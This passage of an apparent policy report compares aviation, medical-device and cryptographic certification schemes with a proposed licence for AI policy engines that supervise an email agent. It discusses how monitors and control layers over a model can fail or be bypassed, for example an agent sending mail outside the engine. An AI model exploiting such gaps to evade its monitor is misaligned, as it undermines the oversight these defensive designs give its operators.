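The engine still passes all four tests, and the tests still achieve full MC/DC. Neither the requirement nor the code mentions blind copies, so the tester has no prompt to try one. If someone adds a fourth condition, that no blind-copied recipient may be external, MC/DC will require at least five tests, including a pair showing that an external blind-copied recipient alone changes the decision.

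### Checking the tools and the changes

A program that measures coverage can also be wrong. DO-330, the companion standard on tools, sets five levels of tool qualification based on the harm a tool could do. A code generator can put an error into the flight software, so it needs the strictest level when used for level A software. A testing tool can at worst miss an error, so it usually needs the least strict level. It needs the next level up if developers of level A or B software also rely on its results to skip other checks.

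The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, applies similar reasoning to AI tools. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026) suggests that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The harness that runs a policy engine's conformance suite needs the same scrutiny. If the harness counts a crash as a block, an engine that always crashes will pass every test where the right answer is to block.

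When developers change approved software, the FAA expects them to analyse what the change affects and repeat the verification that this analysis calls for. This can cost much less than rerunning every test, which the shop's licence requires, but a mistake in the analysis can leave an affected function untested.

Aviation's equivalent of the shop's editable rules is "user-modifiable" software, which an airline may change without a new review as long as it stays within limits fixed during the original approval. The developer must build the modifiable part to at least the software level assigned to it. A licensor could similarly test the engine with, for example, every attachment limit from zero to one megabyte and let the shop choose any limit in that range. The shop would need a new approval only to go outside it.

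### How Boeing assessed MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail.

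Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and later extended it to low speeds. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists MCAS's reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the stabiliser among the safety issues. If pilots used their trim switches while the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

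Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", which is two steps below "catastrophic". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, traces this rating to Boeing's assumptions that pilots would easily recognise the problem, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, immediately relieve the force on the controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, so the fault lay partly in the official method.

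Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, and the pilots responded. After a design revision in 2016, pilots repeated the evaluation and Boeing kept the same hazard rating. But the tests did not reproduce a faulty sensor or the other warnings it would have set off. On the accident flights, these included a shaking control column to warn of a stall and alerts that the pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

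The sensor fault first caused problems on the Lion Air flight before the one that crashed. The crew countered several nose-down movements, then switched off the electric trim and finished the flight using manual trim. On the next flight, a different crew faced more than 20 such movements in six minutes and did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the recorded data suggest that the crew turned off the electric trim but later turned it back on while struggling with a nose-down aircraft. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

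Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB chairman, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would". His agency, which had not set out to judge the pilots, criticised Boeing for never testing how a combination of warnings would affect them.

### What delegated review missed

The FAA let authorised Boeing employees make many of the approvals on its behalf. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The team did not object to delegation itself, which regulators around the world use.

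Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments as MCAS changed, and it never described the function as a whole in the documents it sent to the FAA. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft crew manual during certification. As a result, the FAA group that assessed training needs was not fully aware of the function.

An audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2021) found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The auditors also concluded that the arrangements did not make Boeing's delegated staff independent enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had heard reports of undue pressure on those staff.

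The process for updating an existing aircraft made this worse. Boeing had to assess the parts it changed and the parts those changes affected. The review team found that this worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their combined effects or how pilots would deal with them. A licence that requires a new test after every edit could have the same flaw if each test covers only the latest edit. For example, ten small exceptions to a rule restricting outgoing email might each seem reasonable but together allow almost anything to be sent.

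The FAA's independence from Boeing remained a problem after the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether to approve the aircraft again. A regulator that runs its own tests can still get unreliable results if the company under review influences how participants perform.

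### Errors in requirements and errors in code

In the two crashes, MCAS behaved much as its design specified. When the sensor reported a high angle of attack, the software pushed the nose down, and it did so again after the pilots intervened. Better checks that the code matched this design would not have prevented those commands.

The redesign of MCAS gives more direct evidence. The FAA asked an independent panel of experts to review it. In May 2019 the panel examined the software records and found no problems with the development process, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020). The panel had high confidence that the software met its requirements, but it assumed that those requirements were complete and final. A more detailed safety analysis then led Boeing to add cross-checks and redundancy to the system.

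Collins Aerospace, the supplier that wrote the software, updated it to match Boeing's corrected requirements. Boeing took over more of the work on requirements, and auditors from the FAA, Europe and Canada checked the process in four stages. The final software met the objectives for level A, and the panel again found that it implemented its requirements faithfully, as it had before Boeing corrected them.

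A message warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed was supposed to be standard on every 737 MAX, but it appeared only on aircraft with an optional display. The panel's report calls this fault a requirements issue in one place and a failure to meet the design requirements in another. Both descriptions could be right if the overall design required the message on every aircraft but a more detailed requirement tied it to the option. A programmer could then have followed the detailed requirement correctly, and testing the code against that requirement would miss the mistake. Finding it would require comparing the detailed requirement with the overall design.

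### A simple monitor for a complex function

Developers can't fully verify some complex functions, such as an autopilot that learned to fly from data. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes run-time assurance, a way to limit the harm such functions can do. The complex function controls the aircraft in normal conditions while a simpler monitor checks that the aircraft stays within safe limits, such as a minimum height above the ground. If the aircraft is about to cross a limit, a switch transfers control to a simple recovery function, which might level the wings and climb.

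Developers can then concentrate on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. They must also ensure that the complex function cannot interfere with these parts, for example by using up memory the monitor needs.

Run-time assurance is the closest aviation counterpart to AI safety-control software. The shop's policy engine acts as the monitor and switch for a model that nobody can fully verify. Refusing to send an email is usually safe, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Its monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work, but not so early that it keeps interrupting safe flight. It is also much easier to measure an aircraft's height than to judge whether an email reveals something private.

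MCAS shows how dangerous it is to let software override people because of one bad reading, although it was not a monitor of this kind. A simple function can be easy to verify and still act on false information. The redesigned system compares the two angle-of-attack sensors, limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, and has the flight control computers check each other. Similarly, a policy engine needs a reliable source other than the model for who will receive an email and whether a manager approved it.

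*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes monitors of this kind for language models. The simplest would look for forbidden words or patterns, while others would enforce rules about meaning or the order of events, or try to predict violations before they happened. Since regulators can't verify a language model's internal reasoning, Ferrando suggests they could require monitoring during use instead. The paper reports no experiments, and he says certification systems would first have to accept evidence gathered while a system runs. He also notes that errors in a rule written by a language model could undermine the monitor.

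### Does the process explain the safety record?

Supporters of aviation-style approval point to how rarely airliners crash. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and credits the FAA's certification process with a major role in this safety record. But it also calls the record a direct result of human capabilities. Pilots often rescue aircraft from technical faults, as the first Lion Air crew did.

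The effect of DO-178C on airliner accident rates is hard to isolate. Almost all airliner software goes through DO-178C or something similar, so there is no comparable group of airliners without it. Backup systems, trained crews, regular maintenance and investigators who look for lessons in every crash also help keep the accident rate low. Some accidents have little to do with certified software, as when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people.

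DO-178C is easier to defend as a way to catch coding errors than as a way to ensure that an aircraft is safe. The standard gives developers many chances to catch such errors, and the review of the redesigned MCAS found that the code matched its requirements. But one review can't show how many errors the process prevented or whether a cheaper process would also have caught them, and it is no evidence that following the standard makes an aircraft safe. Christopher Hart, who chaired the joint review, wrote that compliance with every rule does not necessarily ensure safety, because complex systems can interact in ways the rules don't cover.

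### Machine learning in the cockpit

Machine learning makes traceability much harder. A programmer can point to the line of code that meets a requirement, but a trained model's behaviour comes from a large set of numbers that no one wrote individually. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE have been working on this problem together since 2019 and have a draft standard, ARP6983/ED-324.

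The slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describe a first edition that covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It applies only up to level C, so developers can't use it for software whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. It also doesn't cover language models whose training includes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

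The first edition also leaves out human factors and information security, which the committee is covering in separate documents now in preparation. The omission of human factors matters because the failed assumptions about MCAS were about how pilots would behave.

An early ballot drew roughly 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

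EASA is also writing rules and published its first proposal in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. The consultation closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

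In June 2026 EASA also released draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent. In its September paper, EASA asks whether people can realistically perform the role they are given in normal and abnormal conditions, and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. For the shop, this would mean checking whether a manager who approves hundreds of emails a day reads them.

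### An aviation-style licence for frontier AI

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that governments approve the most capable AI models much as the FAA approves aircraft. A company would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. It would have to describe the model, estimate how its abilities would develop, and show that the agreed safety and security measures were in place.

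During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the company would plan an experiment to demonstrate each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model met every requirement, the regulator would set the conditions for its use and the safety measures that had to continue after release.

The proposal relies heavily on aviation's safety record, but it lists several difficulties. Regulators would need a complete list of requirements and a reliable experiment for each. A company might use a dangerous model internally without approval. A threshold based on computing power might not separate dangerous models from safe ones, and the approval process could slow useful innovation.

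The first of these difficulties would remain even if every company cooperated. Boeing had decades of experience with the 737, and it still missed what a faulty sensor would do to the pilots' workload. AI companies have much less experience of how their models fail, and people can use one general-purpose model for thousands of tasks. The regulator would also need enough experts to question a company's assumptions, or it could depend on the company's account of its own model, as the FAA did with MCAS.

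A narrower system, such as an email agent with a fixed set of tools, would be easier to approve. A regulator could examine its model, policy engine and rules together, as the FAA examines software within an aircraft. But the approval would cover only that combination. If the shop connected the agent to its payment system, someone would have to assess the hazards again before deciding which tests to run.

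## Medical device software: infusion pumps, insulin controllers and approved changes

An infusion pump delivers drugs or fluids into a patient's body at a set rate. The maker needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell the pump, but the hospital writes the dose limits that the pump enforces. This gives the hospital more freedom than an airline, which can change little of the regulator-approved software in its aircraft. The online shop's position is similar to the hospital's when it writes rules for a policy engine that someone else has tested. Pumps and insulin controllers also show how a regulator handles software that must work with other companies' products and that keeps changing after approval.

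### From a list of hazards to permission to sell

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) explains that the agency puts devices in three classes according to risk. A new kind of device starts in class III, which needs premarket approval, the most demanding route. Makers of class II devices can use an easier route, called 510(k), by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. If nothing comparable exists, a maker can ask for "De Novo" classification, and later makers can then compare their devices with that one. Such a comparison is a weak test if the older device has a fault that nobody has noticed.

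Much of the work behind an application is structured around two international standards. The first, ISO 14971, covers risk management. The maker lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm from each could be, reduces the risks, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also keep collecting information once the device is on sale.

IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle, from planning to maintenance. The risk analysis determines the software's safety class, and the class determines how much work the developers must do:

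| Class | Worst harm a software failure could lead to | Development work |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury | Write requirements, test the system, control changes and fix faults |
| B | Injury that is not serious | Also design the architecture, verify the separate units and test them together |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also write and check a detailed design for each unit |

The letters run the opposite way from those in DO-178C, where level A is for software whose failure would be most dangerous. Developers can justify a lower class if something outside the software controls the risk, such as a valve that physically limits the flow. Software that controls a risk takes its class from the harm it is meant to prevent. By this reasoning, if a company treats its AI model as less dangerous because a policy engine checks it, the company should develop the engine to the stricter class.

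The FDA recognises both standards, so a maker can send it a declaration of conformity to show that the device meets the legal requirements the standard addresses. This self-attestation can shorten the review, but the FDA still decides whether the maker may sell the device. Like DO-178C, both standards depend on the maker identifying the right hazards.

### Who checks the laboratories

A reviewer who receives a test result also has to decide whether to trust the laboratory. The FDA's *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA)* is a voluntary way to settle this in advance. The FDA recognises accreditation bodies, which assess laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for laboratory competence, and the FDA's own specifications. The FDA then decides whether to admit each laboratory. A maker that uses an admitted laboratory submits a declaration of conformity with a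 summary of the tests, and the FDA does not intend to ask further questions about the test methods.

Makers sent the FDA 136 submissions with such summaries in 2025, up from 82 in 2024, according to the FDA's *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) Annual Report Calendar Year 2025*. The agency asked for a complete test report only once. The scheme had 102 laboratories at the end of the year.

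The FDA also did four laboratory audits that year. Two led it to expel the laboratory, and the other two were still open when the report appeared. Four audits are too few to estimate how many of the other laboratories have problems, especially if the FDA chose the ones it already doubted. In some cases the auditors had concerns about the integrity of data laboratories had supplied for applications, and the FDA no longer accepts summaries from the expelled laboratories (FDA's *ASCA-Accredited Testing Laboratories*). All of these laboratories had passed two rounds of checks before they joined.

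The scheme covers electrical safety and biocompatibility (whether a device's materials harm the body). It does not cover IEC 62304, the standard for how medical device software is developed. A laboratory can measure the current leaking from a pump, but judging how a team developed its software requires examining the team's records. A licensor of policy engines could use accredited laboratories to run its conformance suite, but it would need a different kind of assessor to examine how a customer chose its rules.

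### Infusion pumps before 2010

Infusion pumps were already regulated when their failures became a national problem. From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 adverse event reports about the pumps, and makers issued 87 recalls, according to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010). Fourteen of these recalls were in the most serious category, for faults with a reasonable chance of causing death or serious harm. The adverse event reports included more than 500 deaths, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010).

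The FDA concluded that many of the reported problems with infusion pumps came from poor design and engineering, and it found these problems across makers and types of pump. Some pumps failed to sound an alarm when something went wrong, and others sounded one for no reason. One had a fault called "key bounce", in which the software sometimes registered a single press of the zero key as two, so a nurse who typed 10 could set a rate of 100. Other pumps had screens that did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. A report of an adverse event does not prove that the pump caused it, and the number of reports has to be weighed against the more than two million pumps that hospitals and other care providers in the United States had.

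The FDA admitted that dealing with each failure separately had not worked. It planned to ask manufacturers for more detail about design and engineering, and for tests in the setting where people would use the pump, such as a home. It also offered to analyse a manufacturer's code before the formal review. In April 2010 it demanded that Baxter recall and destroy all 200,000 of its Colleague pumps in use in the United States, after Baxter had long failed to correct serious faults (Medical Device Network). A regulator can withdraw a product this way, but hospitals then need 200,000 replacements. The owner of a widely used policy engine would face the same problem if it ended many licences at once.

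In a later account, *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, the FDA says it successfully carried out its planned actions. This does not establish that fewer patients were harmed.

### A reference model for pain pumps

In the Generic Infusion Pump project, the FDA also worked with the University of Pennsylvania and the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering on safety models that any maker could adapt. Arney, Jetley and colleagues (2009) published a shared list of hazards and requirements in *Generic Infusion Pump Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements Version 1.0*, and planned to generate conformance tests from it. Makers could check a design against the reference model before applying to the FDA, but they did not have to.

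The project's main example was a pain pump, which delivers a steady dose and lets the patient press a button for an extra one, called a bolus. In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011) built a working pump from the reference model. They first translated the model by hand into a form that a model checker could analyse. A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach, whereas a test tries only some of them. The model had more than 50 states and 100 transitions between them.

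They also translated safety requirements into logic. The rule that no bolus may be possible during the pump's start-up self-test became, in simplified form:

`A[] not (self-test in progress and bolus requested)`

The symbol `A[]` means the statement must hold at every point in every possible run. If the checker finds a run in which the statement fails, it returns the steps that led to the failure.

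Only 20 of the project's 97 requirements could go through this process. The researchers sorted all of them by how someone could check them:

| How someone could check the requirement | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the model | 20 | No bolus during the self-test |
| In a more detailed model | 23 | Recalculate the remaining drug before each bolus |
| Only in the finished pump | 31 | Put a date and time on each log entry |
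| Not until someone rewrites it | 23 | Show "a clear indication" when the drug library is not in use |

The model satisfied all 20 requirements, partly because the researchers had changed it. For example, the original had no time limit for some steps where the pump waits for a user, so they added limits that would trigger an alert. They also had to narrow some requirements. One requires the pump to sound an alarm when its calculated drug volume falls to a set level. The model left out the calculation, so the checker could only confirm that the alarm follows once another part of the software reports a low volume. If that part gets the volume wrong, the patient may run out of medicine even though the proof holds.

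A tool then generated code from the verified model. The researchers wrote extra code by hand to connect it to the motor, sensors and buttons of a used pump, and they considered this step the most likely to introduce errors. The proof did not cover the extra code, so they ran conformance tests that gave the model and the pump the same inputs and compared the results. In one test they paused the pump for longer than the permitted time, and it raised the alarm, as the model did. They chose and ran the tests by hand, and the prototype did not yet have all the sensors of a commercial pump.

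A policy engine suits this method better than a pump does because it has no motor or drug reservoir. With a public reference model, any company could generate the required decision for a sample request and compare it with its own engine's decision. But someone would still have to write requirements precise enough to check, and almost a quarter of the pump project's requirements were too vague or depended on the pump's surroundings.

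### Drug libraries

Many newer pumps, called smart pumps, hold a drug library, a list of drugs with dose limits. A hospital can vary these limits by patient type and ward. If a nurse enters a dose beyond a soft limit, the pump warns the nurse, who can override the warning. A hard limit stops the infusion until the nurse enters a lower dose. The drug library is the closest medical parallel to a customer's rule set in a certified policy engine, because the hospital can change the limits without changing the software that enforces them.

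The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003) describes the kind of mistake that a drug library can catch. A doctor ordered nitroglycerin, a heart drug, in micrograms per minute, but someone programmed the pump in micrograms per kilogram per minute. The pump multiplied the dose by the patient's weight and delivered 60 times the intended amount.

Suppose the order was for 10 micrograms a minute and the hospital had set a hard limit of 400. The mistaken dose would be 600, so the pump would block it. If the order had been for 5 micrograms, the same mistake would give 300, and the pump would allow it. The limit has to be high enough for patients who need a lot of the drug, and the pump has no record of what the doctor ordered for this one. The shop's size limit on attachments had the same weakness.

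A pump can also apply a correct dose limit to incorrect data. Many of the worst accidents with pain pumps involved the wrong drug concentration. If a nurse enters 1 milligram per millilitre for a drug that contains 10, the pump delivers ten times the dose shown on its screen. Because the pump compares the displayed dose with the limit, the overdose can pass the check. The reference model included a step for checking the drug and its concentration, but the user decided whether the check passed.

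*A Controlled Trial of Smart Infusion Pumps to Improve Medication Safety in Critically Ill Patients* (Rothschild et al., 2005) tested whether drug libraries reduce errors in practice. The researchers studied heart surgery patients at one hospital, switching the pumps' dose checks on in some periods and off in others. The pumps kept logs throughout, which let the researchers look for errors in both kinds of period. They found 180 serious medication errors. The rate was 2.03 per 100 patient-pump-days with the checks off and 2.41 with them on, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

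Nurses bypassed the library in about a quarter of infusions while the checks were on. On many pumps a nurse can do this by entering a flow rate without naming the drug, which is useful when a patient urgently needs a drug that isn't in the library. The researchers thought poor compliance probably explained part of the result. The trial therefore shows that a working rule engine may not reduce errors if people can easily bypass it, but it leaves open whether dose limits help when staff use them.

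Later evidence suggests that even full compliance would not prevent most harm. Researchers reviewed the records of 4,604 critically ill adults at two hospitals, before and after the hospitals introduced smart pumps. They found 100 preventable injuries from intravenous drugs, only four of which involved the kinds of error that the pumps' safety features addressed. Many of the others happened because staff did not monitor a patient closely enough or act when a problem appeared. The study examined only injuries that occurred, so it could not count any that the pumps prevented.

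A conformance test of the pump would have found neither problem, because the software can apply every limit correctly to the doses it receives. The requirement for a clear warning when the library is not in use might have discouraged bypassing, but Kim and colleagues found that requirement, among others, too vague to verify. A licence for a policy engine could instead require the engine to record how many of the agent's actions went through it. The shop would then need a second record, such as the email server's own log, to find any messages the agent sent by another route.

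### Insulin controllers and their special controls

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin, and too much or too little can be dangerous. An automated controller reads a glucose sensor, calculates a dose and commands a pump. Older systems came as a single package. In December 2019 the FDA authorised Tandem's Control-IQ, the first controller designed to work with separately approved sensors and pumps, and created a new category for such products.

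The category comes with "special controls", which are requirements that every device in it must meet. A controller that does not meet them falls back into class III and needs full premarket approval. The controls therefore work much like licence conditions, although a regulator imposes them. In its classification order, the FDA requires, among other things:

- clinical data from the kinds of patients who will use the controller, and a study showing that they can operate it safely;
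- specifications for the sensors and pumps that may connect to it, with a strategy for ensuring that they comply;
- secure communication, and safe operation when incoming data falls outside the expected range;
- a log of commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections;
- a plan that divides complaints, investigations and accident reports among the companies involved.

The controller may normally take readings only from a cleared glucose monitor and send commands only to a cleared pump. The shop's licence set no such standard for the programs that supply information to its policy engine.

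The maker must also prove that therapy stays safe when a connection fails. Failing closed, by stopping all insulin whenever the controller loses the sensor, could let the patient's glucose rise to a dangerous level, while continuing a high dose could make it fall too far. The designers therefore have to choose and test a safe fallback for each situation.

These controls reduce risk but do not eliminate it. According to MobiHealthNews, when the FDA authorised the first controller, it warned that the device could still calculate a wrong dose or deliver insulin late.

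### Tidepool Loop

Some people with diabetes built such systems themselves rather than wait for companies to do it. Nate Racklyeft and Pete Schwamb wrote the first version of Loop, an open-source program that ran on a phone and controlled an ordinary insulin pump. Users had to assemble it themselves, which took what T1D Exchange, a diabetes organisation, describes as an intense number of steps. Anyone could read the code, whereas companies kept their dosing algorithms secret.

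In 2018 a nonprofit called Tidepool set out to turn Loop into an approved product. It brought the source code into its own quality management system, and by the end of 2020 it had applied to the FDA, according to a paper summary from Stanford Health Care. The FDA (2023) cleared Tidepool Loop on 23 January 2023 through the 510(k) route, under the special controls for insulin controllers. The app adjusts background insulin automatically and can deliver a correction dose if the user confirms it. It is for people aged six and over and can work with other companies' devices that meet preset acceptance criteria (ACP's *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing* (2023)).

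Much of the evidence came from people who were already using Loop or had just started. According to Innolitics, a firm that catalogues device clearances, the Loop Observational Study followed them for up to 12 months, collecting glucose and dosing data, questionnaires and weekly surveys about problems. This gave the FDA evidence from daily use that a short laboratory test could not provide. But people who build their own medical software may be unusually skilled and careful, so their results may be better than an average patient's.

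When Tidepool's chief executive, Look, announced the app's clearance in *Tidepool Loop has received FDA clearance*, the app was not yet available. A cleared controller needs a cleared pump whose maker agrees to connect to it. The algorithm eventually reached patients in twiist, a pump system from Sequel Med Tech that the FDA cleared in 2024 and that is now sold across the United States (HME News, *Sequel Med Tech's twiist now available nationwide*).

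Competitors have since entered the category. The FDA cleared a controller from the French company Diabeloop in December 2025, and Diabeloop (2026) plans to launch it in the United States in 2027 on the same twiist pump. In February 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared an algorithm from Medtronic, a large pump maker, under the same rules. Because a regulator sets the requirements, a new controller can qualify without permission from an older competitor, although it still needs a commercial partner. With Android, by contrast, the company that enforced compatibility also sold the dominant product.

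The clearance covers Tidepool's product but not the copies of Loop that people build themselves, so determined users can still use an unapproved version.

### Approving a change before making it

Developers often improve AI software by training its model on new data. If every improvement needed a new application, makers might leave a worse version in use. The FDA therefore lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes described in it without applying again.

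The FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. An earlier draft dealt only with machine learning, but the final guidance covers AI more broadly (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025). *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) recommends a three-part plan that describes the planned changes, explains how the maker will develop, validate and release them, and assesses their effects. The guidance applies to all three routes to market. It also covers labelling and the maker's quality system, and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

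A hypothetical app warns adults with diabetes when their glucose is about to fall too low. Its plan lets the maker retrain the model on data from more adults who use the same sensor. Before releasing a new version, the maker must test it on records never used for training. The new version must predict at least 90% of the low readings and give no more than one false alarm per user per week.

The maker retrains the model, and the new version predicts 93% of the low readings with 0.8 false alarms a week. The plan permits this change, so the maker records the results and releases the update. If the new version had predicted 95% but raised 1.4 false alarms a week, the maker could not have released it under the plan, even though it would have missed fewer low readings.

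Next, the maker wants to offer the app to children. It trains a version on children's data, which predicts 94% of their low readings with 0.7 false alarms a week. These results are better than the plan requires, but the plan covers only adults, so the maker still needs a new application. Children may eat, exercise and respond to alarms differently, and the FDA has not considered what could go wrong for them.

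The shop's licence could use a similar plan for changes other than choices within a pre-approved range. The plan could let the shop add a new employee to the list of internal recipients after running an agreed set of tests, then report the new hash. Letting the agent send customer records to an outside supplier would still need the licensor's approval, even if the engine passed every existing test, because nobody wrote those tests for that use.

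Such a plan needs to compare every version with a fixed minimum or with the version that the FDA reviewed. If the app's plan had instead let each version predict up to one percentage point fewer low readings than the version before it, ten compliant updates could have taken the model from 93% to 83%. The maker also needs fresh test data from time to time, because developers who repeatedly see results from the same records will start to choose models that happen to suit those records.

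The FDA has published draft guidance that extends predetermined change control plans to medical devices in general, with examples that include changes to packaging, raw materials and some software (Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*). The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the final version as a priority. An international forum of device regulators has agreed on principles for such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The EU's AI Act also allows for changes that a provider planned before certification.

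## Cryptographic modules: automated testing as a condition of government sale

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, signs messages and protects keys. It can be a software library, a chip or a sealed box in a data centre. US federal agencies may buy only cryptographic modules certified under FIPS 140, a government security standard. A government server sets and marks part of the test automatically, so this scheme is closer to the proposed licence for policy engines than any scheme in aviation or medicine is. The scheme dates from 1995, and certified modules have since failed in several ways.

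### What a certificate is worth

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the programme together. NIST treats data protected by unvalidated cryptography as if it were unencrypted. An agency that has to encrypt data must therefore use a validated module, meaning one that has a certificate, to comply with federal information security law. There used to be a waiver, but a 2007 update to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions for the Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2003) records its removal.

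The rule applies to buyers, not sellers, so a company whose module fails can still sell it elsewhere, but it loses the federal market. It also loses the many private companies and foreign government bodies that have the same requirement, according to *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026). A certificate doesn't guarantee a federal sale. In 2018 Congress restricted agencies from doing business with certain named companies, and NIST's *Archived Notices* warned that validation would not exempt those companies.

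More than 1,000 validated modules are active, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016). One is the module for the Go programming language, whose certificate lasts until 12 November 2031. The certificate applies only when the module runs in its approved mode, and it gives no assurance about the security of keys loaded from outside. Unlike Sun's "all modes" rule for Java, FIPS 140 allows an unapproved mode and leaves the buyer responsible for not using it.

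Requiring buyers to purchase a certified module does not prevent them from switching off its approved mode. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) repeats a sales engineer's remark that over 90% of his company's customers for certified hardware modules do so, though this is one person's estimate.

### How the server marks a product

The automated part tests algorithms, such as a method of encryption or a hash function. NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* describes the exchange:

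1. The tester tells the server what the product supports, for example which lengths of message its hash function accepts.
2. The server generates test cases to match and sends the inputs, known as test vectors.
3. The tester runs the inputs through the product and sends back its outputs.
4. The server checks the outputs and returns a verdict.
5. Once every algorithm in the session has passed, the product can apply for a place on NIST's public list.

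For the hash function SHA-256, the message "abc" must produce a value that begins ba7816bf. A product that returns anything else has a fault.

Anyone can practise on a free demonstration server, but only accredited laboratories can use the one that leads to a certificate. NIST never receives the product, so it relies on the laboratory to run the inputs through the product itself and not through another program known to work.

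A module must pass the algorithm tests to get a certificate, but the laboratory also examines its source code and the maker's documents, and tests how the module behaves. According to 808bits, the module must be able to test itself when it starts and to erase its keys. At the top three of the four security levels, hardware must also resist or respond to tampering. The laboratory then sends its evidence to the government reviewers, who may raise questions before issuing a certificate.

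### What right answers can't show

NIST's 2011 *CMVP handout* reported that 61% of the modules brought in for testing had security flaws that their makers corrected during testing. NIST concluded that without the programme the government would have had less than an even chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography. The 61% figure covers the laboratories' work as well as the automated tests, and the handout doesn't show how serious the flaws were.

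Known-answer tests work best on functions with a single correct output. They are good at finding a misread specification or a mishandled message length, but they can check only a sample of the possible inputs. The encryption standard AES has 2^128 possible keys at its shortest key length, and each can encrypt 2^128 different blocks of data. A programmer could plant a fault that appears for only one combination of key and block, and the server would almost certainly never try it.

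A server that compares only outputs can't detect faults that leave the output correct. OpenSSL, a widely used open-source cryptographic library, had such a fault in its code for ECDSA, a type of digital signature. The signatures were correct, but the time the code took to compute them could leak information about the secret key.

OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* also lists a 2026 flaw in how two parties agree on a shared key. The module checked the other party's value against a number supplied by that party instead of the module's own, so an attacker could supply a number that made the check pass. A test could catch this only if someone thought to send a mismatched number.

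Randomness is even harder to test. A random number generator given a fixed starting value produces a known output, so the server can check the generator's arithmetic. In real use, however, the starting value must be unpredictable, and correct outputs cannot prove that it is. NIST tests sources of randomness in a separate programme.

### Dual_EC_DRBG: correct code for a suspect standard

Dual_EC_DRBG was a NIST-approved method for turning a short random seed into a long supply of random numbers. The standard fixed two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together and so multiplied by whole numbers. The generator keeps a secret number, *s*. In each round it multiplies Q by *s* and outputs most of the x-coordinate of the result. It also multiplies P by *s*, and the x-coordinate of that point becomes the next value of *s*.

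Now suppose someone knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. From one output they can recover the point *s*Q by trying about 65,000 possibilities, because the generator holds back only 16 bits. Then they multiply that point by *d*:

*d* × (*s*Q) = *s* × (*d*Q) = *s*P

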